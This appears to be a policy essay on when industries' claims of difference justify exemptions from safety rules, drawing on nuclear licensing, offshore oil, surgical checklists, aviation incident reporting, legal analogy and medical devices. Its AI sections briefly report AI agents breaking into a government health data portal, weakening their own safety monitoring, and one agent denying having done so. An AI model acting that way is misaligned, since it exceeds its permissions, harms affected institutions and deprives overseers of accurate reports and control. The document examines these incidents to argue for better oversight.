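One change that the NRC completed in October is easier to defend. Developers may now support an application with test results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy or War Department. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that developers must identify any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety, such as a different site. This helps with the old complaint that new designs had no track record, and developers must still produce evidence.

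### Oklo's first application

Oklo, a Californian start-up, was right that older rules did not fit its reactor, but it lacked the evidence its application needed. In March 2020 it applied to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora at the Idaho National Laboratory. The reactor would use sealed tubes called heat pipes, rather than pumped water, to carry heat away from the core. The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives the agency's account of what followed.

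The application had gaps that would normally have stopped the NRC from accepting it, but the agency devised a new two-step process and accepted the application anyway. In the first step, which was supposed to take five months, the NRC and the applicant would settle four basic matters: which regulations applied to Aurora, what the worst credible accident was, which equipment mattered for safety, and how much of the project needed formal quality checks.

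By November 2020, the NRC and Oklo had dealt with the question of which regulations applied. The NRC had reviewed the regulations that Oklo considered irrelevant to its design, though it had not yet ruled on the exemptions Oklo wanted. The dispute had therefore moved forward on the older rules, but not on other issues.

For its accident analysis, Oklo had invented its own method of choosing the worst credible accident. It also said that its Aurora reactor needed no safety-grade equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. This could be true of a very small reactor, which produces little heat and holds less material that could escape. But the NRC needed to see how Oklo had reached that conclusion, and the company gave it mostly concepts. The technical review then stopped for months at Oklo's request. In July 2021 Oklo sent two reports on its methods.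 The NRC found them too vague for anyone to repeat the analysis, and said the revised versions sent in October added nothing of substance.

Oklo could have taken an easier route by using the industry's method for reactors not cooled by water. The method covers how to choose which accidents to analyze and how to classify equipment. Oklo had tried it out earlier, and the NRC endorsed it in June 2020, but Oklo stayed with its own method.

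In January 2022 the NRC refused the application for lack of information. It made no finding that Aurora was unsafe and said Oklo could apply again. Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, blamed the agency's attachment to old rules and told Bloomberg Law, "It's not surprising, because we're doing something new." The record supports him only in part. The NRC usually required data from similar plants, which was a problem for every new design, but it had departed from its own procedure to accept this application. It still couldn't get answers about what might go wrong in this particular reactor, and any sensible rule would require them.

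OceanGate could dive without anyone's approval, but Oklo needed a licence before it could build, so the missing analysis delayed Oklo and put nobody in danger.

Oklo has since changed the design. The current Aurora draws on an experimental reactor that ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994, so the company can cite thirty years of operating experience. Oklo broke ground in September 2025 under an Energy Department programme for pilot reactors and is also seeking an NRC licence for later commercial use. World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) reports that the department approved Oklo's preliminary safety analysis in June. The analysis covers the reactor's hazards, its possible accidents and the controls against them. The NRC had tried and failed to get much of this information from Oklo in 2020 and 2021.

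## What happens when one industry borrows another's safety practices?

Oil companies and hospitals have both borrowed safety practices from industries that many of their own people thought were too different from theirs. Safety cases probably made North Sea platforms safer. One study found far fewer deaths after surgical teams began using a checklist modelled on those in cockpits, but a much larger study found little difference. Hospitals also copied aviation's incident reports, with disappointing results. The borrowers who did badly had mostly copied a document or form without the training, independence or legal powers behind it.

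### Safety cases in the North Sea

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform 120 miles off Aberdeen, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the explosion cut the main power and disabled the control room, and that the fire-water supply failed soon after. The disaster killed 167 people and cost an estimated £2 billion, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin.

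Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case, as Britain already required of large chemical works. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive, which supervised those works, to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Regulations made in 1992 required each operator to show that it managed safety adequately and would reduce the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation unless the Executive had accepted its safety case.

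Some drilling companies said the regulations did not suit them. Their managers pointed out that Piper Alpha was a large production platform and doubted that its lessons applied to drilling rigs. That argument has looked much weaker since the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in 2010. Another manager complained, with more justification, that the company had to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design.

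The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The Executive's assessors had raised 13 problems that companies had to solve before their safety cases could be accepted, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. Companies' responses included new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. On 13 installations whose safety cases gave enough figures, the expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to about 1.2 once the planned work was done. Three old platforms accounted for most of the improvement.

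These were forecasts rather than counts of deaths, and the Executive was judging its own regulations. It acknowledged that other changes since the disaster had helped. In an Aberdeen University survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others mainly credited Cullen's report. No accident on a British platform since has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha, but such disasters were also rare before it.

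The regulations did less to involve workers in safety. More than a fifth of the 1,102 workers who answered a questionnaire thought the Executive itself wrote the safety cases. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, by a Glasgow professor, described employers marking workers who raised safety problems as "not required back".

### The Gulf of Mexico

American oil companies resisted a milder rule. From the early 2000s their federal regulator wanted every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system, a complete set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote many of the industry's technical standards and also lobbied for it, fought to keep these systems voluntary. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling noted in *Changing Business as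 Usual* (2011) that many of the same operators already worked this way in the North Sea and Canada. That made it hard for them to argue that such systems did not suit offshore drilling.

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in US waters. Federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that sealed a well, and the contractor, Halliburton, had used cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. In a survey a few weeks before the blowout, 46 per cent of the crew members questioned thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

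The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that regulation and company culture matter a great deal. It doesn't show that safety cases lowered the European rate, because the European figures include Norway, which has a different system.

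### A nuclear institute for oil

The commission wanted the oil industry to set up a safety body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, because an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

INPO inspects every nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other nuclear companies. The team spends two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads out the grades in a private room to the heads of all the companies (26 in 2011). Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot, and a plant that gets a 5 shuts down. Plants with good grades pay less for insurance, and a company that left INPO would risk losing its insurance.

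INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the 1980s, INPO inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy the inspectors. The commission eventually ordered the plant to shut, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

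Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, accepted some of INPO's principles but said his industry was always moving to new places and introducing new technology. Reactors stay in place and come in a few known designs. The oil industry was also more fragmented than the nuclear industry, and its executives wanted assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, the federal regulator, expected companies to worry about revealing trade secrets to inspectors from rival firms.

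Several of these differences were real. WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further* counted about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf. But *Changing Business as Usual* pointed out that nuclear companies had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, when each behaved like an "island unto itself". There were about as many exploratory rigs as nuclear sites, so a new body could have inspected the riskiest rigs first and added others later. The government controlled access to the oil, so it could have made membership a condition of drilling. The differences were reasons to adapt INPO's methods to oil, as the commission proposed.

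The industry instead created the Center for Offshore Safety within API, although the commission had insisted that the new body be separate from the industry's lobby group. The Center publishes guidance, accredits auditors and collects accident data from its members, but membership is voluntary. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). They suggested that the Center could leave API and that membership could become compulsory.

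Even so, drilling in the Gulf has become safer. After the spill the government made safety management systems compulsory, and in 2023 the National Academies found that most of the industry had considerably improved how it managed the risk of major accidents. Claims Journal's *Oil Drilling in Gulf Safer, but Concerns Linger, Report Says* (2023) reported that the Academies partly credited the Center, along with a new federal safety agency and better technology. But federal inspectors still had little power over contractors, who make up 80 per cent of the workers on rigs. Safety+Health reported that the Academies also found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, the main thing the commission had wanted from an INPO for oil.

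The United States still does not require safety cases offshore. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) noted that the regulator's rules on safety management systems also did not include the British goal of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. A company can therefore have all the required procedures without having to convince anyone that they make its rig safe enough.

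### Checklists in surgery

In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because its crew forgot to unlock the controls. Pilots then began using checklists for steps that even an expert might forget. Surgeons asked to do the same could fairly object that patients vary much more than aircraft of the same type, which are nearly identical. A pilot who finds a fault can also usually stay on the ground, but some patients will die without an immediate operation.

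This is a good argument against a list that tells a surgeon how to operate, but a poor one against checking that the team has the right patient or that no sponge is missing at the end. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items of this kind, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the work, said not everyone on the operating teams was happy to try it (WHO's *Checklist helps reduce surgical complications, deaths*).

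Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the list in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and rural Tanzania. Each hospital had a local leader and management support. The researchers told these leaders where their hospital's practice was weak, held a teleconference with each team and visited every site. Staff translated the list where necessary and fitted it into their usual routine. Trained data collectors recorded patients' outcomes in hospital for up to 30 days.

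In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when Ontario's government promoted checklists across the province. From July 2010, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The researchers compared operations in the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with those in three months afterwards.

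| | Eight hospitals, before | After | Ontario (101 hospitals), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

In the eight hospitals, the death rate fell by almost half. The fall in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario figures are consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20 per cent, but not with one as large as in the eight hospitals.

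The way the hospitals introduced the checklist may be part of the explanation. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran a special programme, but the ministry did not require teams to train together or set a standard for introducing the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubted such figures (The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*). In one Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist, but that may be because teams skipped items when a patient was already in serious trouble.

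Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. Staff using the checklist confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour, and three of the eight hospitals in the first study had to change where staff gave the antibiotics. Across all eight, correct antibiotic use rose from 56 to 83 per cent. At one of the poorer hospitals it rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. In the four richer hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But complications there fell clearly, from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent, so a better starting point can't fully explain Ontario's results.

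The first study probably overstated the effect as well. It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. The Ontario study had no control group either, and it counted complications from administrative records, which miss some. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a later trial at two Norwegian hospitals, where researchers introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The checklist can evidently help surgical patients, even though surgery differs from flying, but ordering hospitals to use it does not guarantee much benefit.

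### How aviation collects its mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the scheme with FAA funding. NASA had aviation experts but no power to punish anyone.

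Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports to NASA. Its analysts read them, sometimes call the sender for more detail, and then remove anything that would identify the person. The FAA cannot use these reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days also usually avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out another way. NASA sends urgent warnings to whoever can remove the hazard and publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter, so people who report can see that somebody read what they wrote.

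Offshore drilling lacked such a channel in December 2009, when a Transocean crew nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea. Transocean also owned the *Deepwater Horizon*. According to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, the British authorities kept their report on the near miss confidential, and Transocean's own advice never reached the *Deepwater Horizon*. The commission thought events at Macondo might have gone very differently if the *Deepwater Horizon*'s crew had learned from the near miss.

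Hospitals in many countries began copying aviation's incident reporting around 2000. England set up a national system in 2003, and by the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year. But staff usually filed reports through their own hospital, where the people who read them might also make decisions about the reporter's career. Many staff never heard what came of their reports. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both industries, argued that health services had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them.

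The number of reports is also a poor guide to how much harm a hospital misses. In 2012 US federal inspectors estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had picked up only about 14 per cent of the harm done to hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. Staff often had not realised that they should report an event. Aviation's scheme misses many events too, but NASA uses it to discover hazards and does not treat the number of reports as a measure of safety.

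### What AI has now

A few laws already require AI developers to report accidents. Under California's 2025 law on frontier models, large developers must tell a state office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's definition of an incident mostly covers cases where someone has been hurt or the risk of catastrophe has clearly risen, so it leaves out many near misses of the kind pilots report. The European Union also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

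OpenAI has voluntarily published more than this. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Most of the cases had happened in May or June. Other developers can learn from them, but OpenAI decides what to publish and when, and it has a commercial interest in those decisions.

The people affected by an incident may also hear about it too late. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). For about three months, the officials responsible for the portal did not know they had a weakness to fix. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the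 incident "completely unacceptable".

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors should carry out a fresh review after a serious incident, with access to confidential information and the freedom to choose their own methods. This would resemble an aviation investigation. It would not replace a scheme like NASA's, because the auditors would only come after somebody had recognised an incident as serious.

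### Is AI itself the obstacle?

AI does differ from aviation in that an agent's account of its own actions may be false, whereas a pilot can usually explain a mistake. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation. AI incident reports therefore have to come from people and monitoring software, backed by records of what the agent did. Aviation investigators rely on flight recorders for similar reasons. A record of an agent's actions may not explain why it acted, but it lets others check their own systems for the same behaviour.

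Monitoring is easiest when a developer runs the model on its own computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use, and found that 15 could build on technology that large commercial providers already operate. These methods work less well when people run open-weight models on their own machines, where a developer may never hear about failures unless users report them. That is a reason to accept reports from anyone, as NASA accepts them from mechanics and cabin crew as well as pilots.

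Secrecy can also be justified, since a detailed report of a break-in might help somebody repeat it. Software companies therefore tell the owner of the vulnerable system first and publish the details after it is repaired. The same practice would have warned Australia early without helping attackers.

None of this makes incident reporting unsuitable for AI. It may even be more useful there than in medicine, because a fault that one user finds in a model may affect every user, and the developer can often correct it for all of them at once.

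### What has to come with the practice

A borrowed practice can change a good deal in form. The eight hospitals adapted the checklist to their own routines, and an organization other than NASA could run an AI reporting scheme. That organization would have to be one that neither sells AI nor punishes the people who report to it. It would also need enough experts to investigate the reports, a duty to warn those at risk quickly, and a way to share what it learned with the people who reported and with other developers.

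Participation can't depend entirely on goodwill, as the Center for Offshore Safety has shown. INPO can rely on peer pressure partly because insurers and a regulator can act against a company that ignores it. For AI, a law could require developers to take part and to pass on reports from their customers and contractors.

The protection should cover individual engineers, users and researchers who report in good faith. It should not let a company escape liability for harm just by reporting it. Similarly, a pilot can get protection for an honest mistake but not for an accident or a crime.

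## How can a sound claim of difference be told from a self-serving one?

Every new industry differs from older ones in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A difference counts against a rule only if the rule depends on the feature that differs. An aviation rule can therefore work for a company that is unlike an airline.

### Which similarities matter

British judges faced this problem after a customer fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. In 1932 the House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed the customer a duty of care, because carelessness could foreseeably cause harm and the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later extended the duty, for the same two reasons, to engineers whose bad repair made a lift collapse, although a lift is nothing like a bottle of ginger beer. Another court refused to extend it to a defective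 crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Judging by overall resemblance would have given the wrong answer, since a lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting similarities does not work. It discusses an argument from 1785, in which the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets had inhabitants because they orbit the sun and spin like the Earth, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but they had little to do with what living things need.

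An extra similarity can weaken an argument from analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The microbes are better evidence for life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy. The two things must share observable features. In the familiar case, those features must be causally connected to whatever one hopes to infer about the new case. The two things must also have no known essential difference. Physicists, for example, once learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

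The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can say which differences are essential without knowing what the analogy is for. It prefers a later version by Paul Bartha, in which we first work out exactly why the conclusion holds in the familiar case, then check whether the new case lacks anything the conclusion depends on.

Testing a claim that AI is too different for a safety rule means listing the rule's assumptions and checking whether each one holds for AI. A recall works only if the maker can get the product back or switch it off, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has a good argument against relying on recalls. Publishing the weights doesn't weaken the case for reporting accidents, because the developer can describe a failure without getting the model back.

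Even a good analogy usually shows only that an idea is worth trying. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways lightning resembled laboratory electricity, suggested that pointed metal rods might attract it, and asked for an experiment. Surgeons who borrowed the checklist from pilots also had to find out whether it worked.

Many writers on AI have compared it with nuclear technology, and critics reply that the two are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies dominate its development, and software is harder to detect than uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviewed 43 works, found that such differences don't make the comparison useless. For example, some researchers want governments to control advanced computer chips as they control the material for nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful here because chips are also physical objects with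 a concentrated supply chain. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone can copy a finished AI model, which has no equivalent in nuclear weapons. These differences help show what controls on chips could achieve and where governments would need other measures.

People also choose comparisons for their effect. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a weapon, and describes how they influence policy. Calling AI a product suggests product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise while a model is still in development. In lawsuits over image generators, plaintiffs have called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of pictures, and anyone who accepts that description has nearly accepted that the software infringes copyright. Others compare it to an inspector who takes every possible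 measurement of a work of art.

Maas thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right about broad comparisons, but evidence can disprove a claim that a particular rule would fail.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) told a conference on internet law that its subject was no more a distinct field than the law of the horse. Many court cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them, but he argued that a student who wants to understand those cases should study the general law of sales and injuries.

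Easterbrook, a federal judge, also warned that lawyers' predictions about new technology were likely to be false. He expected his own knowledge of computer networks to be outdated in five years, "if not five months". He advised governments to make property rights clear and otherwise mostly let people make their own arrangements. His doubts should concern people who claim a technology is new as well as people who write rules, because someone who can't predict what a technology will do can't be sure that an old rule will fail.

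Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse* with an old rule that did fail. Many places forbid shops to sell pornography to children. The rule works in shops because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, even one in disguise. Website operators in the 1990s could not tell which visitors were children, so the rule's assumption that sellers can recognise them was false online.

Lessig wrote that cyberspace "has no nature", meaning that people had designed it and could design it differently. A government could change a rule to suit the internet, or get companies to change the internet so that the rule worked. In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against showing indecent material to children online, partly because checking ages was difficult. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. Age checks had become possible by then,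 though they have drawbacks, including for privacy.

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, took a position between Easterbrook and the enthusiasts who thought no existing government could rule the internet. He calls a technology exceptional if the law or its institutions must change systematically, not just by a few new statutes, to keep the existing balance of values or to replace it where necessary. His examples include railways, which helped make negligence a general basis for liability, and radio, for which the United States created a federal commission in the 1920s.

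Railways and radio both got new law, and radio also got a new regulator. Neither escaped regulation by being exceptional. By Calo's definition, proving that AI is exceptional makes a case for major changes to the law, which could mean more rules or fewer.

In *Major Technological Questions* (2024), Abramowicz and Duffy make the best legal argument for fewer rules. They want courts to hesitate before applying an old law to an important new technology if the law's assumptions "plainly do not apply" or its meaning is unclear. Their approach would cover only rules that seriously obstruct the technology. They argue that it would encourage invention and let legislators learn from experience before they decide. They admit that it would mostly work against regulation.

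This makes sense for judges, who can refuse to stretch a law but can't easily design a better one. It works less well if the legislature then fails to act, as Congress did on steamboats for 14 years after the first serious proposals.

### Six tests

The six tests below are a synthesis of these ideas and the industrial cases. No court or regulator uses them as a set. Three help to judge whether a claim of difference is sound:

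1. Can the industry name the working assumption that fails? "AI moves too fast" is too vague to check. "No agency could review each update before customers get it" is specific, and anyone can compare it with a company's release dates.
2. Would the difference remain if the law required registration, disclosure or slower release? If not, the difference comes from the way companies currently do business. It may still be worth keeping, but its defenders have to say why.
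3. Does the proposed alternative protect as well? The fair comparison is with how well the old rule works in practice, including the harm it does by delaying useful products.

A government that accepts the claim still has to decide whether to grant relief, by which is meant an exemption or a lighter rule. The other three tests are about that decision:

4. Does the firm say the same to investors, insurers and other regulators? A company has less reason to exaggerate a danger to investors than to play it down to a safety agency, so a mismatch is worth investigating.
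5. Do those who would bear the losses have a say? They need the relevant facts as well as a chance to speak, or somebody independent who will speak for them.
6. Does the relief expire unless evidence supports it? If it doesn't, the public has to prove that the exemption was a mistake, often with data that only the industry has.

Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* shows most clearly why an expiry date is needed. American agencies generally have to justify a rule with evidence, answer objections and defend it in court, so they tend to wait until they know more about a new technology. Meanwhile the industry grows, finds allies and gains customers who don't want to lose its products. By the time the agency has its evidence, it may no longer have the political support to act. Wansley thinks this happened with e-cigarettes and with fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock.

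He proposes letting agencies temporarily restrict a new technology while they run experiments on it. They would then have to write a rule or lift the restriction. He accepts that this would work poorly for some dangers, especially catastrophic ones, since nobody could ethically run a trial that might cause a catastrophe. A temporary exemption is a milder version in which the industry can operate from the start but has to produce evidence to keep its exemption.

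If an industry can't name an assumption behind the old rule that fails in its case, the rule should normally stay. If it can name one, but the danger remains and the industry has no equally protective alternative, the government should adapt or replace the rule rather than grant an exemption.

### How the old claims score

The table applies the tests to six industries. For genetic engineering, it covers scientists' case for relaxing the laboratory guidelines, and for reactors, the case for rules that aren't based on water cooling.

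| | Steamboats | *Titan* | Swaps | Motor cars | Genetic engineering | Advanced reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named an assumption that failed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference would survive a change in the law | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative protected as well | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Same account to other audiences | Not known | No | Partly | Not known | Partly | Not known |
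| People at risk had a say | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Relief depended on evidence | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Several of these scores are debatable. Steamboat owners get "partly" for the failed assumption because ignorance about explosions justified delaying design rules but not pressure tests. They get "no" for a lasting difference because research could reduce that ignorance.

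OceanGate was right that *Titan*'s hull had no recognised standard, but longer testing would have reduced that problem. The company talked publicly about innovation, while its chief executive complained privately about the cost. The passengers' consent counts only partly, because they agreed without the facts they needed.

Swaps are the hardest case to score. The point about cornering the market would hold under any law, but it did not address the danger of a default. A reporting law would have let regulators see who owed what to whom. The securities industry stressed that the two sides negotiated every term of a swap, but the President's Working Group found that many swaps already had similar terms. Taxpayers later had to rescue AIG. The score for them is "partly" because Brooksley Born had spoken up, without success, for people outside the contracts.

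Motor cars get "partly" for protection because Parliament had to add to the 1896 rules for decades. Other road users depended on the responsible government department to act for them. Genetic engineering would score worse if the table covered engineered crops, because the rules for these had gaps. The relaxed laboratory guidelines had no expiry date, but they get a "yes" for evidence because the experiments were done before the guidelines were relaxed. Reactors get "probably" because developers must still demonstrate safety, but none has yet run a reactor under the new framework.

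The three industries that named a real and lasting difference were also the three whose claims held up. This is weaker evidence for the tests than it looks, because the tests came from the same cases. A fair trial would apply them to other industries.

The tests about relief separate the cases less clearly. Parliament set no expiry date for the car rules, yet the motorists were right. Meeting these tests can't show whether a claim is true, but it can limit the harm if the claim is false. An expiry date also does little if legislators keep postponing it, as Congress has done for commercial spaceflight.

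### When companies say they are the same

Companies also claim to be the same as others when that benefits them. Biotechnology companies told safety regulators that genetic engineering was a more precise kind of breeding. But to get patents, they had to show they had made something new. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed General Electric to patent an oil-eating bacterium because it was markedly different from anything found in nature.

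Both claims could be true, because a bacterium can be new enough to patent and no more dangerous than its relatives. So a company that tells two agencies different things may have a good explanation, but the agencies should ask for it.

American law gives medical device makers a strong reason to claim sameness. Since 1976, a company has been able to avoid full approval for many devices by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for full approval. The shorter review makes sense for a slightly different bandage or syringe, but a device can qualify by resembling an earlier device that qualified in the same way, so small differences can add up.

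The FDA cleared a metal-on-metal artificial hip, the ASR XL, through this route without requiring a clinical trial. In 2010 its maker, DePuy, recalled it worldwide because too many patients needed another operation. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced the hip's chain of supposed equivalents through 95 earlier devices, in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The rule was based on the assumption that resemblance to a device already in use was good evidence of safety, which was false for this hip.

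Boeing made a similar claim about the 737 MAX, which it began delivering in 2017. It told airlines that pilots who flew the older 737 would need only a short computer course and no simulator time. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. But the MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 how stressing that MCAS was new might mean more certification work and training.

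Boeing left the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor set it off on each of two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all. Light training was unsafe because the new aircraft did not behave like the old one in an emergency. Boeing recommended simulator training in 2020.

Regulators should test claims of sameness as carefully as claims of difference. A company that wants to be regulated under the rules for an older product should name the features of that product that made the rules safe and show that its own product still has them. An AI developer would be making a claim of sameness if it described a new model as a minor update to an approved one.

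### How much rules turn out to cost

Industries often add that an old rule would be ruinously expensive for them. One way to judge such warnings is to check how past forecasts turned out. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares forecasts with outcomes for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and safety at work. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

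But not every rule was cheaper to follow than expected. For the rules of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecasts of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were often accurate. When they were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than planned. Some companies did not comply, and in other cases regulators had misjudged how much pollution there was to remove. The benefits may therefore also have been smaller than expected.

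Forecasters consistently overestimated the unit cost of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let companies choose how to comply, and companies found cheaper methods that nobody had predicted. An AI rule that sets a safety goal and lets developers choose the method might also cost less than expected, though a study of pollution and workplace rules can't establish that.

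The study mainly compared the government's own forecasts with what happened, so it can't show how far companies exaggerate. Some industry warnings have proved badly wrong. In 1974 American plastics makers said they could not meet a strict new limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer. Most were meeting it within about two years, at roughly a quarter of the $1 billion that the government's consultants had predicted. But supporters of regulation often cite this case, and it may not be typical. When a company says a rule would be too expensive, a regulator shouldn't assume that the figure is false, but it can reasonably ask for the calculation and check it again after a year or two.

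### Objections to the tests

Self-interest does not make a claim false. Many of the British motorists who were right about the Locomotive Acts stood to gain from changing them, and the railway companies that had lobbied for strict limits had an interest in them too. So the three tests of whether an industry's claim is sound do not include its motives. Motives are still a reason to check the evidence, especially when only the company has it.

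People also remember disasters and forget needless rules. A sunken ship is easy to see, while the patients who would have lived if a drug had come out two years earlier can't be identified. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, built on this difference to argue more broadly that American law was systematically harsher on new dangers than on old ones.

According to Huber, Congress usually lets an old product stay on the market until an agency proves it harmful, while the maker of a new one has to prove it safe first. Cars, for example, had to meet standards, but each new type of aircraft needed a licence. Agencies that regulated old dangers also had to consider cost. OSHA set a limit on cotton dust that it expected would leave 15 per cent of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have threatened the industry. Agencies that licensed new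 products rarely had to weigh what the public would lose by going without them.

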